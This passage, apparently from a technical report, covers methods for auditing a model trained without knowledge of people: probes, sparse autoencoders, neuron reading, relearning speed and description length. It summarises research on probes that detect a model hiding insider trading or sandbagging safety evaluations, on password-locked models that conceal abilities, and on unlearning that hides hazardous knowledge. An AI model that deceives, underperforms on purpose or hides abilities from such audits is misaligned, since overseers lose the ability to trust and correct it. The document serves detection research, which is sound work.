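Suppose the probe for David's outdated belief scores 80% on the trained model and 74% on the untrained one, where guessing would score 50%. The probe beats guessing by 30 points on the trained model, but 24 of those points don't depend on anything the model learned. They may come from wording, for example if "while he is away" appears only in stories where David misses the move. The testers can credit at most the remaining six points to training. With 500 test stories and independent errors, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about five points, so the difference is only just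 distinguishable from zero, and with 200 stories it would not be.

Description length might show a clearer difference. Suppose the testers have 10,000 stories, and the probe reaches 80% on the trained model after 100 stories but needs 5,000 to reach 74% on the untrained one. For simplicity, suppose each probe guesses until that point and afterwards gives probabilities that match its accuracy. A label costs 1 bit when the probe is guessing, about 0.72 bits at 80% accuracy and 0.83 bits at 74%. The totals are then

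trained: 100 + 9,900 × 0.72 ≈ 7,200 bits

untrained: 5,000 + 5,000 × 0.83 ≈ 9,200 bits

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 10,000 bits, so the trained model's activations save about 2,800 bits and the untrained model's save about 800. That is a much bigger contrast than 80% against 74%. If both probes had learned equally fast, the testers would have much less reason to think that training had taught the model anything about beliefs.

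Voita and Titov report a similar pair of scores for probes that had to identify the relation between two words, such as a shaman and the herbs the shaman uses. The probes scored 75.2% on trained ELMo and 69.1% on a version with random weights, with description lengths of 8,800 and 11,800 bits. The random version kept ELMo's trained word representations, but probes on these alone scored only 55.8%. The random layers added more than 13 points just by mixing in information from neighbouring words.

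### Removing what a probe finds

Even a well-controlled probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by deleting the information from BERT's activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

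A probe was 85% accurate at detecting from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet deleting this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which stayed at 94%. Deleting information about detailed parts of speech lowered it to 12%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56%, so part of the drop came from the number of directions removed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the original deletion procedure also makes random changes to the activations, and that mean projection and LEACE are more targeted.

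Finding that a model doesn't use some information only partly supports the claim that the model is ignorant of it, because that information could become useful after fine-tuning or a change of task.

### Probes for what a character believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, for the beliefs of story characters. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They added a statement to each story, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. They labelled each statement twice, once for whether it was true and once for whether Noor would think it was true.

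The design rules out some shortcuts. Noor would accept "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she didn't, so neither the statement nor what she saw is enough on its own to predict the label. A linear probe can't work out this combination from activations that represent the two facts separately, so it can succeed only if the network has already combined them.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most predicted what Noor believed no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Picking the best of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads inflates the result a little, but if every probe were guessing on 200 test items, the best would score only about 61%.

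The researchers also changed the activations while the model answered questions. They trained another probe on the four combinations of the two labels and took the direction for "Noor believes it, but it is false". Adding this direction to the best heads raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, while random directions had no effect. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. The model got both versions right for 58% of stories, up from 31%, so the change did more than push it towards the outdated answer.

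That may be all it did in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The model's false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of items it answered correctly in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets three conditions for claiming to have found an internal representation: a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it affects the model's behaviour, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts. Mistral's belief directions meet these conditions reasonably well. When Zhu and colleagues took the directions from questions about beliefs and applied them to questions about what a character would do next, false-belief accuracy on the second set of questions rose from 30% to 40%.

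Belief probes may not be specific to minds, since Sahin and colleagues found overlap between beliefs, photographs and Python lists. Testers should therefore try a belief probe on stories about outdated photographs without retraining it. If it does as well on these as it does on stories about beliefs, it detects outdated records in general.

Belief probes can also work on visual scenes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) showed LLaVA-Next-Video videos of characters in a simple grid world and decoded the main character's beliefs from many of the model's attention heads. Testers could use the same design on a restricted model trained only on simulated scenes. But LLaVA-Next-Video is built on a language model, so this result does not show that a model can learn about beliefs from watching scenes alone.

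### Probes for deception

A model can represent deception by a character in a story without deceiving anyone itself. Safety researchers mostly want to detect deception by the model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several kinds of probe on a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights. They then tested the probes on kinds of deception absent from the training examples, including hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Logistic regression, the classifier in the formula above, was the best at distinguishing deceptive responses from conversations unrelated to deception.

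A probe might separate these transcripts from ordinary chats because they look like tests, since Nguyen and colleagues' probe for test awareness classified every insider-trading prompt they gave it as a test. Comparing deceptive responses with honest ones from similar scenarios is a better check. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes did about as well on it as on the comparison with ordinary chats.

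To build a deception probe for a restricted model, testers would need examples of the model deceiving somebody, and there may be none if the restriction worked. They could have the model write false statements about circuits instead, but a probe trained on these might detect only false statements. It could then miss an unsafe bridge design that misleads a reviewer without stating anything false.

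### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property that testers chose to label. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens, needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x from a longer list of features f:

f = max(0, Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

Training adjusts A, a, B and b to minimise the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

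loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f

The penalty, with strength λ, pushes most features to zero on any given input. Each feature then has to account for something that recurs, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.

The method works on large models. Anthropic extended it from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, as described on its interpretability research website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In April 2026, the company also reported there that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts that influence what it writes.

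Results on deception have been less encouraging. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' comparison, a probe built on sparse-autoencoder features did worse than logistic regression. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. The paper suggests that the automatic labels were poor, or that strategic deception arises from computations spread too widely for single features to capture. In insider-trading scenarios, the features did show some clear differences between the model's responses. They evidently contained relevant information, but searching their labels for "deception" was not a reliable way to find it.

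Feature names would be even less dependable in a search through a restricted model. If one feature responds to both a stale database copy and an absent colleague, a chatbot might label it "outdated data" or "false belief", depending on which examples came first. Testers also have to include text about people when they train the autoencoder, because an autoencoder trained only on the restricted model's engineering corpus is unlikely to form features for anything that appears only in stories.

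### Reading single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the units inside each layer, seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such cases. His new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review.

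In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Many odd combinations of jobs seem to arise because what a neuron detects expands gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

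Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a larger scale, using a Qwen model that activates only part of its network for each token. Switching off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random, and passages on the same subject would be harder to tell apart.

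Other groups have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked with Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

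Sceptics say this does not make whole networks understandable. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the number still rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Tigges and colleagues had left out a part of their model that is always active. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from about 8% to 18%.

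If single neurons are as readable as these results suggest, testers could have AI agents describe every neuron in a restricted model, then search the descriptions for people, minds and AI. They wouldn't need labelled examples or have to guess which layer to probe. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent related concepts. A restricted model might therefore have no neuron for false beliefs and still predict them by combining neurons for people, locations and outdated copies.

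### Comparing the internals of two models

The unfiltered twin should contain the representations that the filter was meant to prevent, but their counterparts in the restricted model are hard to find. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Two models that start from different random weights can therefore store the same concept in different neurons or, more generally, along different directions in activation space. A belief probe built on the twin would probably produce noise when applied to the restricted model, even if that model represented beliefs well.

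Comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself is easier, because each neuron has an obvious counterpart. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models neuron by neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Their method helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to a model. It also indicated that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Developers of a restricted model could use the method to check whether the final fine-tuning had introduced anything about people.

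For models trained separately, testers can compare patterns of similarity. They run the same inputs through both models, measure how similar the activations for each pair of inputs are, and check whether the two models agree about which inputs are alike. One common summary is centred kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X holds one model's activations for an input, and the same row of Y holds the other's, with each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Because the result summarises all the inputs at once, two models could score 0.95 because they represent circuits and grammar similarly, even if only one of them separates true beliefs from false ones.

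Testers can also fit a linear map from the restricted model's activations to the twin's, then apply the twin's belief probe to the mapped activations. How to interpret the result depends on the inputs used to fit the map. If these are all about physics, the map may discard the directions that matter for beliefs, and the probe will fail regardless of what the restricted model knows. If they are stories about beliefs, the map may learn to supply the belief information itself, as an overly flexible probe does. Fitting the map on physics and ordinary stories without false beliefs would be a reasonable compromise. Before drawing conclusions from a belief probe that fails to transfer, testers should check that a probe for some physical property, such as whether a circuit is closed, does transfer.

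A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations together, which avoids the need to translate between them. It gives each feature one direction in each model. A feature whose direction is close to zero in the restricted model may represent something that only the twin learned. This needs checking, because the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept appear specific to one model.

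Researchers can also compare where in the network probes succeed. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) used linear probes for concepts related to a model's knowledge of itself, and found similar patterns across the attention heads of four language models with 8 to 70 billion weights. But all four models were trained on text about people and AI, so the results do not show where a restricted model would represent such concepts, if it had them.

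### Probing a model outside its training data

Stories about people would be unlike anything a restricted model had trained on. If one class of story is more unfamiliar than the other, a probe may learn to detect unfamiliarity. This may be what happened when Rathi and Radford's probes recognised medical tokens in models trained without medicine. Testers should therefore pair the stories so that both versions use nearly the same words. They can also set the stories in the model's own subject. For example, an engineer reads a valve setting in a log, someone then changes the setting, and the probe has to show whether the engineer's figure is out of date.

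The restricted model may also represent a concept in a form that the testers don't expect. For example, it might treat the engineer as another device holding a copy of the data. A probe trained on David's wine could then fail on this model, while a probe trained on databases could succeed on both databases and engineers. Training probes on cases about people and testing them on cases about databases, and vice versa, would show whether the model treats people as a special case of a concept it has learned.

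The twin is a useful positive control for the stories and the training procedure, but not for the restricted model's own internals. A closer control is a copy of the restricted model that the developers have fine-tuned on belief stories until it passes the behavioural tests. If the probes work on this copy but not on the original, the method is less likely to be the reason they failed on the original. This control may still be too easy, because fine-tuning on thousands of similar stories could produce a clearer representation than a few stray passages in a large corpus would.

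### When a probe finds nothing

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows that a linear probe can miss information that another kind of probe finds. The probes had to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% for a probe trained on random labels. An attention probe, which learns which tokens' activations to rely on, was right 88% of the time. This is a clear counterexample to Elazar and colleagues' assumption that if a probe is no better than chance, the model can't use the information.

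How a probe combines tokens also matters for other properties. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes probes for high-stakes situations that worked best when they used a weighted or simple average over tokens. A more flexible probe can find more, but it can also learn more on its own, so testers who use one need to repeat the controls with random labels and an untrained network.

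A negative result shows only that this probe could not read the property from this layer on these inputs. It is even weaker evidence about derivable knowledge. If a model would need a page of reasoning to work out that an absent person has outdated information, its activations may contain no trace of that conclusion until it has done so.

Testers should report what they tried and what they could have detected. For example, they might state that linear and attention probes at every layer, trained on 1,500 belief stories and tested on 500, did no better on the restricted model than on an untrained network. They might add that the same procedure scored 85% on the twin and 83% on the fine-tuned copy. With 500 test stories, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points, so the probes could have missed a faint representation.

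## Relearning speed as a measure of latent knowledge

People usually relearn something they have forgotten faster than they learned it the first time, even if they can no longer recall any of it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus turned this into a measure of memory in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and recorded how long he needed to memorise them again. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula for his measure, which he called savings:

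Q = (L − Lₜ)/L

Here L is the time he needed to learn a list, and Lₜ is the time he needed to relearn it after a delay t. Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as the original learning, 0.5 if it takes half as long, and 1 if he still knows the whole list.

Testers can look for latent knowledge in a neural network in a similar way. If a restricted model has latent knowledge of people, a little training on text about people should bring it out. A model without that knowledge should take longer because it would have to learn everything from the text. Relearning can also reveal knowledge that probes miss. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, although the right prompts can still bring out the knowledge.

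Ebbinghaus had two advantages that testers of a restricted model lack. He knew L because he had timed himself when he first learned the list. His syllables also had little to do with anything else he knew, whereas a technical model already knows a good deal that would help it learn about people. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* notes that he was his own only subject, which left it unclear whether his memory was typical. A single fine-tuning run on a single model raises the same doubt, so testers should repeat the run with different seeds.

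### The relearning protocol

Testers copy the restricted model and fine-tune the copy on text about people. At intervals they pause training, give the copy a fixed set of social questions, and plot its score against the number of tokens it has trained on. They discard the copy afterwards.

The relearning curve means little without two others for comparison, one from a model that never had the knowledge and one from a model that has it but doesn't show it. The first is hard to obtain because the restricted model is itself supposed to have never had the knowledge.

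The second is easier, because developers can train an unfiltered twin to hide what it knows. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Testers can confirm that such a model has the ability by entering the password. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used these models to compare ways of finding hidden abilities. They also tested models whose abilities were hidden by circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations behind an ability. They found that many methods worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning and training against refusals worked for circuit-broken models on open-ended programming tasks. This is a good reason to include fine-tuning in any search for latent knowledge.

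Suppose the model that never had the knowledge needs 50 million tokens of training to score 70% on the social questions, while the suppressed model needs 500,000 and the restricted model needs 40 million. With 50 million as L, savings are 0.99 for the suppressed model and 0.2 for the restricted one. The restricted model would seem to have some relevant knowledge, but far less than the suppressed model.

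A single figure like this can mislead because it depends on the models' starting scores. A model that scores 45% before fine-tuning needs a smaller gain to reach the same score than one that starts at 25%, even if both learn equally fast. Testers should publish the full learning curves, including the scores before fine-tuning.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning also teaches the model, so a rising curve may reflect new learning rather than recall. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline. Without one, the number of steps a model takes to regain its score can't establish whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. Quick learning doesn't prove that the knowledge was already there, since Zeng and colleagues' networks quickly got better at sums with zero, which they had never seen before. Some methods also deliberately make a model harder to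 fine-tune, so slow learning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that are little help in guessing one another. For example, knowing the year of one event rarely reveals the year of another. They randomly divide the facts into a training set T and a test set V, apply the unlearning method to both, and then fine-tune the model on T alone. If its score on V rises, the fine-tuning cannot have supplied the answers, so the model must already have had them.

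They also give an exact definition of removal. Consider whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has fully removed the answer (1948) if the weights it leaves behind would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the answer been 1949. In terms of mutual information,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning.

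The definition extends to filtering. A restricted model has no information about when people sleep if it would have ended up with the same weights in a world where people slept during the day. Few models trained on engineering corpora would meet this condition, because the records of electricity demand would be different in that world.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods. One method trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well, another (RMU) disturbs the activations that unwanted text produces, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. The facts included years of events in the 20th century, questions from unrelated school and university subjects, and questions on hazardous topics. Deeb and Roger trained on 628 questions at a time and tested on another 157. They reported a recovery rate:

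recovery rate = (unlearned model's score on V after training on T) / (original model's score on V after training on T)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge, so most of the supposedly removed information was still in the model.

The recovery rate is slightly inflated because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which still recovers 81% of the original model's margin above guessing.

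The method works only if training on T doesn't help with V, so Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people who had random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but that was the best result from several dozen combinations of settings and training lengths. The best of that many guessing models would reach about 30%.

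The birthdays also produced an exception. When Deeb and Roger taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, a restricted model might store facts from its final round of fine-tuning differently from facts it learned in pretraining, and testers should check the two separately.

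In a harder test, the researchers made sure the knowledge stayed in the network. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers while keeping the second half frozen. Then they froze the first half and trained the second to hide only some of the birthdays. The score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, then rose to 83% after training on T.

Shone and Dunlap's later comparison of individual neurons also suggested that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. But failing to recover V does not prove that the knowledge is gone. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, training the model to reveal some of them might not reveal the rest.

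For a restricted model, this method suits arbitrary facts about people, such as where a mathematician worked or which digit people most often choose when asked for a random one. It does not suit skills such as programming, an example Deeb and Roger give, because practice on some problems helps with others. Nor does it suit reasoning about false beliefs, because a model that learns to answer questions about one story with an absent character has learned something about all such stories.

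### Relearning after filtering

If filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, that model should learn it more slowly than a model that had the knowledge and then unlearned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their models, whose training data had been filtered to remove hazardous biology.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from research papers that experts had labelled as relevant, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. This stage caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second stage, a trained classifier selected which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

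O'Brien and colleagues trained several models on 550 billion tokens each, in a main stage on web pages and a shorter stage with more scientific text and practice questions. Their strong filter removed every document the list flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the shorter one. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the shorter one, where it removed about 5% of documents.

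They measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, after removing 405 that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In another version, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer on its own, without showing it the options together. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Model | Biology, options shown together | Biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
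|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were shown together, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, perhaps because general biology was enough to rule out some options. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to explain the low scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 further multiple-choice documents with the relevant biology removed, and each improved by only about two percentage points.

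They then fine-tuned the models on the excluded subject in two passes over 24,453 papers. This took up to 10,000 steps (weight updates, each after a batch of text) and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they gave the same training to unfiltered models after suppressing their knowledge of the subject with circuit breaking, either alone or combined with a second method that trains the model to keep the knowledge hidden even when its activations are disturbed.

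Before this fine-tuning, the filtered and suppressed models showed about equally little knowledge. The suppressed models did slightly worse than the filtered ones when the answer options were shown together and slightly better when each answer was scored separately. But the filtered models substantially resisted relearning for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as the suppressed models withstood. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers had undone earlier forms of suppression within several hundred steps or fewer.

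In a simpler comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the excluded subject instead of on biology papers. The suppressed models quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The suppressed models must already have had the answers, since the articles could hardly have taught them. This extends Deeb and Roger's idea, because the training set doesn't have to cover the subject being tested.

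If a model has been restricted from learning about people, testers could train it further on new text about bridges or circuits that has been carefully audited for information about people. Wikipedia would be the wrong choice because it contains so much of that information. If the model's score on social questions rises after training on the audited text, the text cannot have taught it much about people, so the model probably had the knowledge already. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, because it would rule out only suppression that wears off easily.

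A score can also rise for reasons other than knowledge of the subject. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology papers that a chatbot had rewritten to contain false information. They expected this to reduce the filtered models' scores, but it often increased them. They suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions. Testers of a restricted model could control for this by fine-tuning one copy on accurate descriptions of people and another on descriptions with the facts changed, then attributing only the difference in scores to the accurate text.

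The filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, which also serves as a control. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the collection of papers and had a chatbot write a question about each one that was hard without the abstract and very easy with it. The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt, so poor comprehension does not explain their failures without it. The circuit-broken models often failed even with the abstract, which suggests that suppression had impaired their handling of the subject as well as their memory of it.

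The experiment has limits as evidence about other models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the full question set correctly, so even their best-informed model knew only a moderate amount. They also acknowledge that other ways of eliciting the knowledge might have worked better. The biggest difference is that a filtered model has to learn the facts of virology one by one, whereas many facts about people follow from a few general ideas, so a model restricted from learning about people could improve much faster once it picked up those ideas.

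### Counting the information a model takes in

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from each example, in bits. A learning curve gives only the amount of training. They use the same coding scheme as Voita and Titov, but Alice and Bob train the model itself instead of a probe, and they update it after every answer.

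Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of sending the answers minus what the same number of answers would cost under the final model:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L_final

In this formula, n is the number of answers, and ℓᵢ is the code length of answer i in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model trained on the earlier answers assigns to it. L_final is the final model's average code length on new questions. The subtraction removes whatever the model still can't predict after training.

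Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no answers about people. At the start both are guessing, so encoding an answer takes 1 bit. By the end, a new answer takes only 0.1 bits. The first model guesses for ten answers and then immediately reaches its final level, so its total is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits and its EDL is 109 − 100 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging 0.55 bits per answer, so its total is 550 bits and its EDL is 450 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to take in 50 times as much information to reach its final score, so the first probably had most of the knowledge already.

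Memorising the training answers does not count towards EDL. If the answers were coin flips, each would take about 1 bit to encode throughout training, and new answers would still take 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL would be about zero however long the model trained. Testers can therefore shuffle the answers as a check, as they would a probe's labels.

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation, in which training brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, in which the model acquires a new one. As training data increases, they expect EDL per answer to fall from the start in elicitation, because the first few answers bring out most of the ability, whereas in teaching it can rise before it falls.

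One of their simplified models shows why. Imagine 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts about people, with every training and test question drawn from them at random. A model that has stored all the facts guesses once, learns from the first answer what the testers want, and gets everything right from then on. Its EDL is 1 bit in total. A model that has stored none of them guesses at each fact until it has seen the answer. On average, the EDL per answer is then:

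| Training answers | Facts already stored | Facts not stored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 0.01 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.001 bits | 0.10 bits |

After ten answers, the second model has learned about ten facts, but these come up in only a tenth of the test questions, so it has hardly improved. Each further fact makes the final model better at predicting all the answers counted in the formula, and the EDL per answer peaks at 0.30 bits after about 180 answers. By 1,000 answers, the model has learned everything, and the EDL per answer has fallen because the same 100 bits are spread over more answers.

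A single measurement can be misleading. When fine-tuned on only ten answers, the model that had stored the facts has the higher EDL. Testers need to fine-tune fresh copies on several amounts of data and look at the trend.

The measure also depends on the training method, so testers have to use the same method for every model they compare. A model may learn how to phrase an answer from its first examples, which can make the EDL per answer fall early even when the content is new to it. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself.

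### How little training elicitation needs

Donoway and colleagues report that the predicted trends held in experiments with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The companion study, *Bits That Count* (2026), found that models needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a given performance through elicitation than through teaching. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large share of a model's maximum performance.

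Earlier experiments by Donoway and others limited how many parameters could change, rather than the amount of training data. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

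Limiting the number of trained parameters also limits how much information fine-tuning can add. A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text, and in practice they hold much less. If training that few parameters raised a restricted model's score on hundreds of unrelated facts about people, most of those facts must have been in the model already. The same test on the unfiltered twin would show how much the score can rise when a model has the knowledge.

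This argument is weaker for skills, since 400 characters are plenty for a general rule. Donoway and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers first taught a model to multiply using ordinary notation, then trained it on a different task that required multiplication. Learning to multiply first reduced the information needed for the second task by a factor of about 10 to 100. The second task's EDL trend also changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation, even though the model had never learned that task, only a skill it depends on.

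### Separating knowledge of people from skill at learning

A restricted model could learn about people quickly for the same reason. It would know a lot of mathematics and engineering, and general skill at reasoning makes most new subjects easier. Declèves and Boursier (2026) analyse a simple case mathematically in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*. Their network has to predict a quantity from many inputs, only a few of which matter. If pretraining has left it with starting weights that favour the right inputs, in the right direction, but don't contain the solution, it needs fewer examples to learn the new task, about as few as a standard statistical method that explicitly uses the same information.

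Reasoning about false beliefs may be especially quick to learn. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can resolve a lot of uncertainty when the learner has few possible rules to choose from. When a story asks where David will look for his wine, a restricted model that knows about outdated database copies may have only two candidate rules, that he looks where the wine is now or that he looks where he last saw it. One story with the right answer is enough to choose between them. The model might then pass most other false-belief stories, and its EDL would follow the trend for elicitation, even though it had not previously stored the idea that people can be wrong.

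Such a result would still be bad news in an audit, because it would mean that the model could predict people's mistakes after seeing one example. But the result would reflect derivable knowledge, so improving the filter would not change it unless the developers also removed the pages on databases.

To find out whether a model learns about people quickly because of stored knowledge, testers need comparison models that reason equally well but differ in what they know about people. Developers could train one such model only on software-generated proofs, programs and simulations, with no human-written text, until it matched the restricted model on new problems in logic and mathematics. If the restricted model learned about people no faster than this one, general skill alone could explain its speed. A model without ordinary language would first have to learn to read the questions, so the developers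 would need to write the lessons about people in a notation that both models know.

The unfiltered twin also needs to match the restricted model in reasoning ability. If it reasons better, it will learn faster even on subjects new to both. Testers could save copies of the twin at several points in its training and use the one whose reasoning scores are closest to the restricted model's.

They could also recover something like Ebbinghaus's L by giving each model an equivalent subject that it can't have met before. For example, they could invent a species of creature with its own habits, fears and preferences, then write matching sets of examples about the creatures and about people. The number of examples a model needs for the creatures serves as L, and the number it needs for people serves as Lₜ. Suppose the results are:

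| Model | Examples needed for creatures | Examples needed for people | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 450 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Restricted model | 500 | 400 | 0.20 |
| Model trained on software-generated data | 1,100 | 900 | 0.18 |

The restricted model learns about people more than twice as fast as the model trained on software-generated data. But it also learns about the creatures more than twice as fast, so the two models differ in general skill. Both learn about people slightly faster than about the creatures, perhaps because people's behaviour is more systematic. The restricted model's savings of 0.20 are therefore not evidence that it had stored anything about people. If they had been 0.60, general skill would not have fully explained them.

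The creatures' habits should be arbitrary, with about as many rules and exceptions as the human habits in the other set. If the creatures behaved like people, the twin could use its knowledge of people to learn about them, and its savings would be too low. If they did the opposite of what people do, that knowledge would interfere with the learning, and its savings would be too high.

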